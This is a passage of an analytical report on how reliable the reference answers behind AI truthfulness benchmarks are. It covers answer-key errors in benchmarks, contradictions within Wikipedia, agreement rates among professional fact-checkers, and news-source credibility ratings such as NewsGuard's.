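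Google's broader FACTS suite includes a similar memory test, FACTS Parametric, with 2,104 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the answers using web search, and three people then checked each one against the web. Cheng and colleagues also required every answer to appear in Wikipedia, because most models were probably trained on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the results. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro came first with 76% and Gemini 2.5 Pro second with 63%.

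The team reports that a panel of graders from three companies produced the same ranking, so the choice of grader doesn't seem to explain Google's lead. That check does not cover the choice of questions. A question generally entered the set because Gemini could find an answer to it, which could favour models related to Gemini.

### Checking claims by live web search

A program can also check claims without a fixed answer key by searching the web for pages about each claim and deciding whether they support it. The designating body chooses the search engine and can limit which websites count. The pages the search returns become the references, so the same claim may receive a different verdict a month later. This makes the references easy to revise but a score harder to reproduce.

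In Google's FACTS Search, models may use the Brave search engine, but their answers have to match an answer key. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in December 2025, at 84%.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used live search to check the answer keys of cybersecurity benchmarks. The researchers flagged questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. GPT-5.4 then searched for evidence, using only sources the researchers considered authoritative on cybersecurity, and people validated the results. The answer key was wrong for 238 questions and right for 653. For another 16, both the key and the models' preferred answer were wrong, and 91 remained uncertain.

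The answer key was therefore right in almost two-thirds of these cases, even though many models had agreed on a different answer. Agreement between models can help find suspicious questions, but it is poor evidence that the key is wrong. The researchers did not estimate an error rate for the full benchmarks because they checked only questions on which models disagreed with the key. Their method tests answer keys and does not rank models by truthfulness.

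### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Answers become harder to check as questions become more specialised. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, nearly 1,000 experts contributed its 2,500 questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes.

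In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents to search scientific literature, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that the answers to 29% of them (±3.7 points) directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research, and blamed the incentives for question writers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

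In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, on the forum Hacker News, Metacelsus complained of trick questions. One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the listed answer was oganesson. A chemist could reasonably reject this answer because physicists have only ever made a few atoms of oganesson, or because calculations suggest that it would be solid at room temperature.

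The makers of Humanity's Last Exam revised their paper in response. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a post on LessWrong, reports that their own check found an error rate of 18%. The rate depends on how many experts must object to an answer, and on the health-related questions it rises to 25% if one objection is enough. That is close to FutureHouse's 29%, given that the two reviews used different questions and methods. An answer that conflicts with a published paper may also still be right, because papers conflict with one another. None of these figures applies to the whole exam, which also covers subjects such as mathematics and history.

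FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that it had vetted. Scale AI says on its Scale Labs site that the exam's makers removed some questions and replaced some of those from a backup pool.

Errors in the answer key matter more as scores rise, and scores on the exam have risen considerably since its launch. When Phan and colleagues published the exam in early 2025, the best model scored 8%, and a better key would hardly have changed the results. But with 18% of the answers in a subject wrong, a model that answered every question correctly could score no more than 82% in that subject.

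Selecting hard questions can also increase the share of errors in the answer key. Suppose that writers draft 1,000 questions and get 30 of the answers wrong. A strong model answers 80% of the other 970 correctly and never gives the same wrong answer as the writers. If the benchmark keeps only the questions where the model's answer is marked wrong, it keeps 194 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 3% to 13%.

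Benchmark builders commonly select questions that models get wrong. OpenAI kept a SimpleQA question only if at least one of four model answers was wrong. For FACTS Parametric, Google kept only questions that five models had all failed, then had people check them. Checking after selection is essential because a model's answer may be marked wrong when the mistake is in the answer key, so this method also selects questions with faulty reference answers.

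### Contradictions inside Wikipedia

Wikipedia is the reference set for FActScore and a required source for FACTS Parametric. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) tested how often Wikipedia contradicts itself. Their program, CLAIRE, checked 700 random facts from the November 2024 English edition against the rest of Wikipedia and flagged 44 as having conflicting statements elsewhere. People confirmed a contradiction for 23 of the 44, which is 3.3% of the 700 facts (99% confidence interval: 1.6% to 5.0%).

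The researchers treat this as a minimum, because the program may have missed some contradictions. Across the whole encyclopedia, it would mean at least 37.6 million facts that conflict with another statement. Articles on history had the most contradictions, and those on mathematics and technology had far fewer. In a larger collection of contradictions that the team built, more than half involved numbers, and many of those numbers differed by only one.

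The 3.3% is not an error rate, because when two dates conflict, one may well be right. The study also can't detect a mistake that Wikipedia repeats consistently or that appears only once.

These contradictions carry over into benchmarks such as FEVEROUS, a collection of claims with labels based on Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported conflict with other information in Wikipedia. One concerns François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman who received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515. A Wikipedia table wrongly dated the title to 1492, the year of his birth. An annotator who found the table first could have labelled a true claim as false.

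In AmbigQA, a set of questions that should each have a unique answer, the figure was 4.0%. The result for all these items depends on which article someone consults. The automated version of FActScore avoids part of the problem by using only the page about the person in question. This makes its verdicts more consistent, but if that page is wrong and another is right, a model that agrees with the correct page still loses the point.

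### Faulty examples in fact-checking benchmarks

Fact-checking programs have their own benchmarks, in which each example pairs a document with a statement that the document may or may not support. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 of these benchmarks after filtering out statements that nobody could verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to. That filter alone removed about 42% of the original material.

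Four language models then checked the remaining examples. Where at least one of them disagreed with the human label, three more automated checks assessed its reasoning. This left 344 examples, which the researchers examined by hand, with two people on each. They judged 117 labels wrong and 159 examples ambiguous, together about 16% of the total. In the other 68 cases, the model was wrong. The true share of faulty examples may be higher, because nobody reviewed examples on which all four models agreed with the label.

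In one ambiguous example, a news article used the name "United" and the statement used "Red Devils". Both are names for the football club Manchester United, but the article did not say so. A reader who knows football would accept the statement, while another might reject it. The two researchers who reviewed the examples gave matching answers on only 52% of them in the first round.

The ranking changed after the team corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples. MiniCheck, a small model built for checking facts, fell from second to fifth of nine. OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first. A developer who used the uncorrected examples would have chosen MiniCheck over three larger models that did better on the cleaned set.

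This result may be partly due to how Seo and colleagues found the errors. They reviewed only labels that a general-purpose language model had flagged, so the corrections were likely to favour models of that kind. They excluded the four models they had used for flagging from the ranking, but similar models remained.

*DeepFact* (2026) also found that many apparent model errors may be faults in the labels. Its fact-checking program disagreed with 90 of 200 labels in ExpertQA, one of the 14 benchmarks in the earlier study. Fourteen of the disagreements concerned sentences, such as general advice, that arguably should not have a true-or-false label. The researchers closely examined 36 disagreements and attributed 32 to subjective claims, ambiguity or doubtful labels. However, they were judging their own program, so a review by people who did not know which verdicts came from it would be stronger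 evidence.

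## How often professional fact-checkers agree

Fact-checkers are journalists or researchers who investigate public claims and publish a verdict on each one. Benchmark builders often use these verdicts as reference facts, as in FactCheckQA. They usually take the verdict of whichever organisation checked the claim, so if another organisation would have reached a different verdict, a model's score depends partly on which one did the checking.

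Several teams have measured how often fact-checkers agree, mostly in the United States. Some concluded that fact-checkers disagree more than people suppose, while others found that they almost never contradict each other. Most of this research involves three American organisations: Snopes, which has investigated rumours since 1994, and PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, which both date from 2007 and concentrate on politics. Each rates claims on its own scale, as does Newtral in Spain.

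| Fact-checker | Ratings |
|---|---|
| PolitiFact | True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False, Pants on Fire |
| *The Washington Post* | Geppetto Checkmark (true), then one to four Pinocchios |
| Snopes | True, Mostly True, Mixture, Mostly False, False, and labels such as Unproven, Miscaptioned and Satire |
| Newtral | True, Half True, Misleading, False |

Fernández-Roldán and Teira (2024), in *The epistemic status of reproducibility in political fact-checking*, compared the scales of PolitiFact, Newtral and the Italian organisation Pagella Politica. They found that the three scales correspond only at True and False.

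### Exact ratings match about two-thirds of the time

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact's and the *Post*'s ratings of statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. The two organisations gave the same rating to 49 of the 77 claims they had both checked (64%), but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.47.

The two figures together imply a chance agreement of about 31%:

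(0.636 − 0.314) / (1 − 0.314) = 0.47

Chance alone would have produced about 24 matches. The organisations had 49, about 25 more than chance. Full agreement would have produced about 53 more than chance.

On a five-point scale, two checkers who spread their ratings evenly would match 20% of the time by chance. The rate is higher when both favour the same ratings. If both gave one particular rating to half the claims and divided the rest evenly among the other four, they would match 0.5² + 4 × 0.125² = 31% of the time by chance.

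For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) hired three experienced freelance fact-checkers to rate 207 news articles. Facebook supplied the articles, which its software had selected because they were widely shared, dealt with civic or health topics, or seemed likely to be misleading. The fact-checkers first practised on 20 articles, spending up to half an hour on each, and discussed their differences. They then researched the rest independently. Each fact-checker rated every article as true, misleading or false, or answered "can't tell".

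All three raters agreed on 102 articles (49.3%). Two of the three agreed on another 87, and all three differed on the other 18. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.38.

Three raters are less likely to all agree than two, so the 49.3% can't be compared directly with Lim's 64%. Each article has three pairs of raters. All three pairs match when the raters are unanimous, and one pair matches when only two of them agree. The average pair therefore matched on (102 × 3 + 87) / (207 × 3) = 63% of the articles, almost the same as Lim's rate. Kappa is lower because chance agreement was higher, at about 41%.

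Results from Brazil are similar. *Assessing the consistency of fact-checking in political debates* (Lelo, 2023) examined the work of five organisations during the 2022 presidential campaign. Of 600 fact-checks, 142 overlapped, and the verdicts agreed in 97 of those, according to the dataset paper *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025).

The largest comparison covers almost seven years of fact-checks. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, collected 11,639 from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, and used software to find claims that both had examined. The software paired 749 Snopes claims with a matching PolitiFact claim, and the two ratings were identical in 521 of those pairs.

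| Study | Who rated | What they rated | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | PolitiFact and *The Washington Post* | 77 claims by US candidates | 64% |
| Allen and colleagues | Three freelancers | 207 articles from Facebook | 63% (average pair) |
| Lelo | Five Brazilian organisations | 142 overlapping fact-checks | 68% |
| Lee and colleagues | Snopes and PolitiFact | 749 pairs of claims | 70% |

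The rates are similar partly by luck, because the scales differ and a longer scale gives raters more ways to disagree. Still, the conclusions people have drawn from these rates differ much more than the rates themselves.

### Most disagreements are about degree

Lee and colleagues are known for a more favourable figure. They read the 228 pairs with different ratings and found only one real contradiction. They sorted the differences as follows:

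- 98 arose because Snopes has more labels, such as Miscaptioned and Scam
- 59 arose because the organisations concentrated on different parts of the claim
- 57 involved claims that were similar but not the same
- 13 arose because Snopes wrote earlier, when nobody had enough evidence
- 1 was a contradiction.

Fact-checkers can rate the same claim differently because they focus on different parts of it. For example, Snopes and PolitiFact both checked a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise in 2022. Snopes rated it False, and PolitiFact rated it Mostly False. Both reported that salaries had not changed since 2009, but PolitiFact gave the claim some credit because the budget for lawmakers' offices had gone up.

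The one contradiction concerned Ben Carson, a Republican politician who wrote in 2014 that anyone involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked a claim that Carson had said this about illegal immigrants who vote. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact pointed out that the word could include any American and rated it Mostly False.

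The figure of one contradiction in 749 pairs probably overstates how often fact-checkers agree. When the team tested its matching software on Lim's data, a quarter of the pairs it matched were not the same claim. The researchers looked for such mismatches only among the 228 pairs with different ratings, and found 57. They did not check the 521 pairs with identical ratings, although two unrelated claims can both be rated False. Removing only the 57 known mismatches would raise exact agreement to 75%. If a quarter of the identically rated pairs are mismatches and are removed too, it stays at about 70%.

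Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, also found that most disagreements were about degree. They searched a *Post* database of 30,573 false or misleading claims by Donald Trump for 513 statements he made as president that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse. For 109 statements with a severity rating from both organisations, the correlation between the ratings was 0.45, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Most differences were a single step on the scale, and only six were two steps.

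For example, Trump claimed to have won awards for environmental protection. The *Post* gave this four Pinocchios, its rating for the worst falsehoods. PolitiFact rated it Half True because Trump had once received an award for donating land in New York State after a plan for a golf course fell through.

Markowitz and colleagues report near-complete agreement on whether a statement was false at all. However, the *Post* database omits statements that its staff judged true, so the researchers could not use it to find cases in which PolitiFact found a falsehood and the *Post* did not. They could only test the reverse. PolitiFact had rated another 64 of Trump's statements True or Mostly True, and only one of them appeared in the *Post* database. The researchers also searched Snopes and FactCheck.org for the statements in 100 randomly selected PolitiFact fact-checks. Snopes had checked 8 of them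 and FactCheck.org 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact about whether a statement was true.

The missing true statements also tend to lower the correlation, because small differences in severity matter more when most ratings fall at the false end of both scales.

### Why the conclusions differ

Measured agreement depends heavily on how a researcher treats neighbouring ratings. Lim released an early version of the study in 2017, and *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes its kappa of 0.52. Lim also reported in that version that 14 of 70 claims had received completely opposite ratings, which led to headlines that fact-checkers could not agree on what was true.

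Poynter (2017) checked the ratings and found no claim that one organisation had called true and the other false. Lim had divided each scale in half, with Half True and Two Pinocchios in the upper half, and Mostly False and Three Pinocchios in the lower. Four of the "opposite" pairs combined Mostly False with Two Pinocchios, which fall just either side of the dividing line. Poynter is a journalism institute that owned PolitiFact by 2018, so it had an interest in the result, but anyone can repeat the count from Lim's tables.

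Editors at PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* said their rating scales do not match. PolitiFact's Angie Holan thought one Pinocchio could correspond to either Mostly True or Half True, and the *Post*'s Glenn Kessler described the line between two and three Pinocchios as fuzzy.

Measured agreement depends at least as much on the choice of claims. Lim's published paper reports good agreement on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements that deserve a rating such as Half True. A sample with many plain falsehoods will therefore make fact-checkers look consistent. Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, found high consistency in checks of television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 US campaigns, but she counted every degree of inaccuracy as the same verdict.

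Marietta, Barker and Bowser looked for difficult cases in *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (2015), which compared PolitiFact, the *Post* and FactCheck.org on three disputed subjects. All three agreed with the scientific evidence that climate change exists. They disagreed about the consequences of the national debt, and only PolitiFact had examined the influence of racism. In the study by Allen and colleagues, the average correlation between fact-checkers was 0.69 for nonpolitical articles and 0.56 for political ones.

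A common scale would remove some of these differences, but recent work suggests that many would remain. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with fact-checking experience to judge single claims from AI models' answers about the news. The specialists had two options and a shared rule to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.47 while the team was developing the test and 0.39 on the final set of about 300 claims.

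If each specialist marked about a fifth of the claims false, an alpha of 0.39 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 80%. That is higher than in the older studies, as expected with only two options. Most of the remaining disagreement arose because some specialists applied the rule more strictly than others. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two people could read the same diplomatic statements and disagree about whether "most" states had said so.

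Wilde and colleagues asked more senior experts to settle the disagreements, but even the settled labels were open to question. An AI judge marked as false more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true. A senior fact-checker reviewed these claims and found that 60% were false or had an identifiable problem. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained.

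Experts can disagree even when they are given the same evidence. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) describes a test in which five medical experts judged the same five claims using the same research abstracts. Their agreement remained low after several rounds of improvements to the instructions. Five claims are too few to estimate a general rate of agreement, but the experts' differences cannot have come from finding different evidence.

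### What this means for a model's score

A model that reproduced every Snopes rating would score 100% against Snopes, but on the 749 matched claims it would give PolitiFact's exact rating only about 70% of the time. A model that copied PolitiFact would have the opposite result, so whoever chose between the two organisations would decide which model ranked first.

A *source-swap test* scores the same answers against a second reference set in this way. The result depends on the scale as well as the sources. If the designating body merged True with Mostly True, and False with Mostly False, the model that copied Snopes would match PolitiFact on 74% of the claims. If the body penalised only outright contradictions, the same answers would score almost 100%.

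A very high score can also overstate a model's truthfulness. A model that matched PolitiFact's exact rating 90% of the time would agree with PolitiFact much more often than Snopes does. It would probably have learned PolitiFact's rating habits, such as when to choose Mostly False over False, along with the facts.

A low score should also be compared with how often fact-checkers agree with one another. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a test by Renault and colleagues in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, agreed with professional fact-checkers on 57.9% of posts. Three fact-checkers had rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. This result does not show that Grok was wrong about the other 42%, since the fact-checkers hired by Allen and colleagues differed from one another on 37% of articles. Grok's score would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which the three fact-checkers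 in its own test agreed.

*Fact-check?* compares Grok's verdicts with those of another AI system, Perplexity. Among the posts it could resolve, Perplexity confirmed 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. These rates are higher, but the two models may make the same mistakes.

Allen and colleagues warn against treating one fact-checker's ratings as the truth when training a model, and their results suggest using a panel's average instead. They asked four journalists to rate the same articles as the three freelancers. The correlation between two people's ratings averaged 0.62 among the freelancers and 0.67 among the journalists, while the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was 0.81. A panel's average is therefore a steadier reference than any one member's rating, although it costs more and hides the disagreements.

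#### Converting verdicts to a common scale

A benchmark that draws on many organisations has to translate their verdicts, which adds another source of error. Some organisations do not use ratings. Full Fact, in the United Kingdom, instead writes a verdict of a sentence or more, which lets it explain which part of a claim is wrong. In interviews for *Show Me the Work* (2025), fact-checkers acknowledged that labels are easier to understand. Several struggled to explain exactly how they reach a verdict, and some mentioned instinct.

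Altuncu and colleagues sorted the verdicts of 39 organisations into six categories. They could assign 72,309 fact-checks by rule because the verdicts were short and clear. A language model labelled the other 45,803, and people reviewed the 1,564 labels with the lowest confidence. In a test, the model chose the right category 85% of the time. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) describes a similar conversion for French and German fact-checks, using a table of standard labels and rules for phrases at the start of a verdict.

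A simpler option is to keep only claims with clear verdicts, as FactCheckQA's main test does. This makes the answer key more reliable by removing the claims on which fact-checkers are most likely to differ. It also reduces coverage, and excludes the half-truths that politicians often use.

### Which claims get checked

Agreement rates cover only the claims that both organisations checked. Lim's 77 claims made up 24% of the *Post*'s fact-checks in the sample and less than 7% of PolitiFact's, or about one in ten across both. In the collection by Altuncu and colleagues, more than one organisation had checked 2,977 of 113,762 claims, or 2.6%. That figure is rough because software matched the claims and nobody checked the matches by hand.

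Overlap can be much higher when an organisation tries to cover everything. The *Post* tried to record all of Trump's false or misleading claims as president, and its database included 77% of those that Markowitz and colleagues took from PolitiFact. For President Joe Biden's first 100 days, it included 6 of 11, a sample too small to compare the two presidents.

*Community Notes* (2025) counts 185 organisations in 70 countries that had joined the International Fact-Checking Network or were renewing their membership. Of these, 59 wrote mainly in English, while 24 languages had only one organisation each. In those 24 languages, a body that designates only the network's members as sources would have to rely on a single organisation's judgment, with no second opinion to compare it with.

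Organisations choose claims in different ways. PolitiFact asks whether a statement is verifiable, significant, likely to spread, and likely to make an ordinary person wonder if it is true. The *Post* takes many suggestions from readers. FactCheck.org usually drops claims that turn out to be true, so its published verdicts are mostly negative. Lee and colleagues found that 29% of Snopes' verdicts were True or Mostly True, compared with 11% of PolitiFact's. A model that calls too many claims false would therefore lose fewer points when scored against PolitiFact's verdicts than against Snopes'.

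Volunteers also make different choices about what to check. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compares tweets that volunteers checked through Twitter's Community Notes programme with tweets that other users answered by linking to a professional fact-check. Only 581 of about 63,600 tweets, or 0.9%, were in both groups.

Many claims are never checked. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* reports that local American fact-checkers examined just over 1,300 claims between January 2022 and that year's election, and left thousands more unchecked. In Brazil, according to *We Follow the Disinformation*, fact-checkers mainly select political misinformation about national controversies. Even an accurate reference set made from their work would contain little about other subjects.

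#### Complaints of political bias

American conservatives often accuse fact-checkers of targeting Republicans. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans, and half of Americans overall, considered fact-checkers biased. In 2018 the Media Research Center, a conservative group, began publishing its own ratings of fact-checks.

Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, counted how often fact-checkers examined each member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. After accounting for factors such as prominence, they found that Republicans did not receive more fact-checks than Democrats. These counts do not show whether fact-checkers choose equally doubtful statements from each party or judge them equally strictly.

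Allen and colleagues responded to the complaint differently, by having politically balanced groups of ordinary Americans rate the articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. With 22 ratings per article and the publisher's name shown, the group's average correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.66, slightly above the 0.62 between individual fact-checkers. Democrats' ratings were closer to the fact-checkers' than Republicans' were, even for nonpolitical articles, though the participants were not a representative sample of either party. A balanced group may be harder to accuse of bias, but the designating body still has to choose its members.

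### Whether agreement shows that fact-checkers are right

Uscinski and Butler (2013) argue in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* that fact-checkers' method is unsound. They object that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it contained only one, and rate predictions about events that have not happened. They think both practices rest on the assumption that political facts are never ambiguous, so anyone who disagrees with the fact-checker must be lying.

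Fernández-Roldán and Teira give an example of the first problem. Newtral examined a claim that Marine Le Pen's party and the Spanish party Podemos had voted in the European Parliament against a liberal proposal to recognise Juan Guaidó as president of Venezuela. The claim raised separate questions about whether the liberals had made the proposal and who had voted against it, but Newtral gave it a single rating of Misleading. A model that answered both questions correctly would have no obvious way to match that rating.

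In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler drew examples from outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently, and that they gave no figures for how common the bad practices were. Amazeen's own study found high consistency between fact-checkers.

Uscinski (2015) replied to Amazeen in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases. He also wrote that Amazeen had still not addressed predictions or disputed claims about causes.

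Uscinski is right that agreement alone cannot establish accuracy, because fact-checkers can share errors, just as two medical tests can. Fact-checkers also read each other's work, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. When PolitiFact rated as False a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack, it cited an earlier Snopes article that had rated the claim Unproven.

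But shared bias is a poor explanation for many of the matching verdicts. Fact-checkers can use payroll records to check whether members of Congress received a raise, regardless of their opinion of Congress. Markowitz and colleagues also checked ten of Trump's statements themselves, without consulting any published fact-check. All four researchers agreed on eight statements. On the other two, three agreed and the fourth was uncertain. Their results matched the published verdicts, but the sample was small, and both organisations had already found fault with all ten statements.

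The criticism is stronger for claims about causes and the future. The organisations that Marietta and colleagues studied disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Fact-checkers have to judge such claims using forecasts and economic theory, because no record available at the time can settle them.

Critics and fact-checkers also disagree about which statements are matters of fact. In 2018 the news site RealClearPolitics launched a project to classify the work of six American fact-checkers. Poynter (2018) reports that the project classified 99% of Snopes' checks as dealing with fact rather than opinion, but only 70% of the *Washington Post*'s. The project's leader, Kalev Leetaru, also criticised a *Post* fact-check that gave four Pinocchios to a Trump address on immigration, saying it rated true statements false because they lacked context. Sal Rizzo of the *Post* objected that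 this misrepresented the fact-check, which had based its rating on five statements, not two. Leetaru published a reply defending his original reasoning.

Leetaru was partly concerned about the power fact-checkers had gained since Facebook began using their verdicts to limit the reach of posts. Snopes had recently rated as false a satirical site's joke article about CNN buying a washing machine to spin the news. Facebook reduced the article's reach and warned the site, then withdrew the penalty. Nobody argued that the story was true, but there was a dispute over whether it should have counted as a claim.

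Fernández-Roldán and Teira think fact-checkers must choose between strict rules and flexible standards. Strict rules, of the kind a computer program can follow, would make verdicts reproducible but would rarely help to hold politicians to account. Flexible standards are better for catching political lies, but different checkers will apply them differently. Reproducible verdicts probably matter more for an AI benchmark than for a newspaper. A designating body could limit its answer key to single claims that public records can settle, though the key would then omit many of the political claims people most want to check.

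## How far raters of news sources agree

A designating body can also choose whole outlets and use everything they publish as its reference set. It can pick them by *credibility rating*, a score given to an outlet or website instead of to a single claim. One rating then covers thousands of articles, including many that no fact-checker will examine.

NewsGuard, a US company launched in 2018 by the journalist Steven Brill and the former *Wall Street Journal* publisher Gordon Crovitz, sells such ratings and says they cover more than 35,000 online sources. Its chatbot, NewsGuard AI, answers questions about the news using only material from about 12,000 publishers that its journalists have vetted, so the company's choice of publishers determines what the chatbot can tell users.

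### How NewsGuard scores a website

An analyst judges each site on nine criteria. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, gives the points for each.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish a significant amount of false or seriously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors regularly and openly | 12.5 |
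| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses who owns and funds it | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard gives a site either all the points for a criterion or none. It accepts that this makes some scores less precise, but considers partial points unworkable when people have to rate thousands of sites. It calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60, and "Credible with Exceptions" if it scores 60 to 74. Satire sites, and platforms that mainly host users' own posts, receive a written description but no score.

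The first two criteria account for only 40 of the 100 points, so the score depends on openness as well as accuracy. A site that publishes nothing false would still lose 45 points if it rarely issued corrections, mixed news with opinion, named neither its owner nor its writers, and did not label its advertising. Its score of 55 would make it "unreliable". A site that often publishes serious falsehoods will usually fail the first two criteria, but if it passes the other seven, it scores 60 and counts as credible with exceptions. Probably few real sites fit either description, but the score allows both, which matters to a body that designates sources for their accuracy.

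If an analyst thinks a site may fail a criterion, NewsGuard contacts the publisher before publishing the rating. It includes any comment from the publisher in the "Nutrition Label", a written explanation that accompanies the score. At least one senior editor and both chief executives review every label, and NewsGuard publishes complaints on its website.

Raters sometimes revise a rating after the publisher objects. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reports that NewsGuard changed its rating of the *Daily Mail*'s website after an executive there disputed it. NewsGuard withdrew its findings that the site repeatedly published false content and used deceptive headlines, and admitted it had made a mistake.

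Publishers can also raise their scores by changing their practices. According to NewsGuard's *Updates to Ratings*, nearly a quarter of rated sites have done so. The site in the example above could move from 55 to 62.5 by naming its owner, without changing its reporting.

### Six sets of ratings compared

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings to test whether raters with different methods reach similar results.

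| Rater | Method | Sites rated |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Nine weighted criteria | 8,178 |
| Lasser and colleagues | Researchers merged published lists of problematic sites | 4,767 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) | Reviewers rate factual reporting and political bias | 3,216 |
| Iffy index | Lists sites to which MBFC gives low credibility | 1,388 |
| Ad Fontes Media | Panels with left, right and centre members rate articles | 283 |
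| Eight professional fact-checkers | Each rated how far they trusted a site | 60 |

Lin and colleagues found correlations between pairs of rating sets that ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. When they compared only the order in which raters ranked the sites, the range was 0.32 to 0.90. They describe this as substantial agreement, which is fair for the upper end of the range but generous for 0.32.

The Iffy index probably explains some of the weakest results. It lists only unreliable sites, so the team gave every listed site a 0 and every other site a 1. Whatdoesitmean.com therefore got a perfect score because it was not in the index, although the fact-checkers had rated it 0.00 and MBFC 0.11.

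#### How the combined score was built

The team then produced one score for each of 11,520 websites:

1. Convert each rater's scores to a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Use software to predict the missing ratings from the ratings a site does have.
3. Repeat the prediction with different settings, and keep the version in which the raters agree most.
4. Calculate the weighted combination of ratings that best captures the differences between sites, a method called principal component analysis.

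The resulting score captures 68% of the variation in the ratings. It runs from 0.00 for Natural News to 1.00 for Reuters. The team left out NewsGuard's ratings because NewsGuard does not allow researchers to publish combined scores that include them. The results were very similar with those ratings included.

Most of the individual ratings behind the combined score are predictions. Apart from NewsGuard and the Iffy index, the four raters could have given 46,080 ratings to the 11,520 sites, but they gave only 8,326, or 18%. The software predicted the rest. In simulations, the method recovered missing ratings fairly well. However, the third step favours agreement, so the combined score is weaker evidence that raters agree than the original correlations are.

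### Why a high correlation does not settle which outlets get in

A high correlation shows that two raters put outlets in a similar order. A reference set either includes an outlet or excludes it, so the designating body also has to choose a cutoff.

NewsGuard allows researchers to publish only five example scores. The table shows the five 2022 scores that Lin and colleagues published beside Ad Fontes's scores for the same outlets.

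| Outlet | NewsGuard | Ad Fontes |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The two raters rank these outlets in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But a cutoff of 0.60 would exclude Fox News on NewsGuard's scores and admit it on Ad Fontes's, although its two scores differ by only 0.04. The raters would agree on the other four outlets, for a kappa of 0.62. They would agree on all five with a cutoff of 0.55, while a cutoff of 0.85 would have them agree on Fox News but disagree on *The New York Times*.

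Five outlets are too few to compare the two raters in general. The same problem arises wherever many outlets score close to the cutoff, and it can affect the outlets people argue about most. MSNBC's combined score is 0.59 and Fox News's is 0.53. A cutoff of 0.50 admits both, 0.55 admits only MSNBC, and 0.60 admits neither. A designating body could therefore change the political balance of its reference set by moving only the cutoff.

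The ranking of sources can also vary. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models* reports that NewsGuard now scores Fox News 20 points above MSNBC.

Raters also use their scales differently, so a cutoff that suits one may not suit another. Lin and colleagues found that 80% of the sites the fact-checkers had rated scored below 0.60, compared with 29% of those Ad Fontes had rated. The fact-checkers were not necessarily stricter, because 40 of their 60 sites came from lists of highly partisan or fake news sites.

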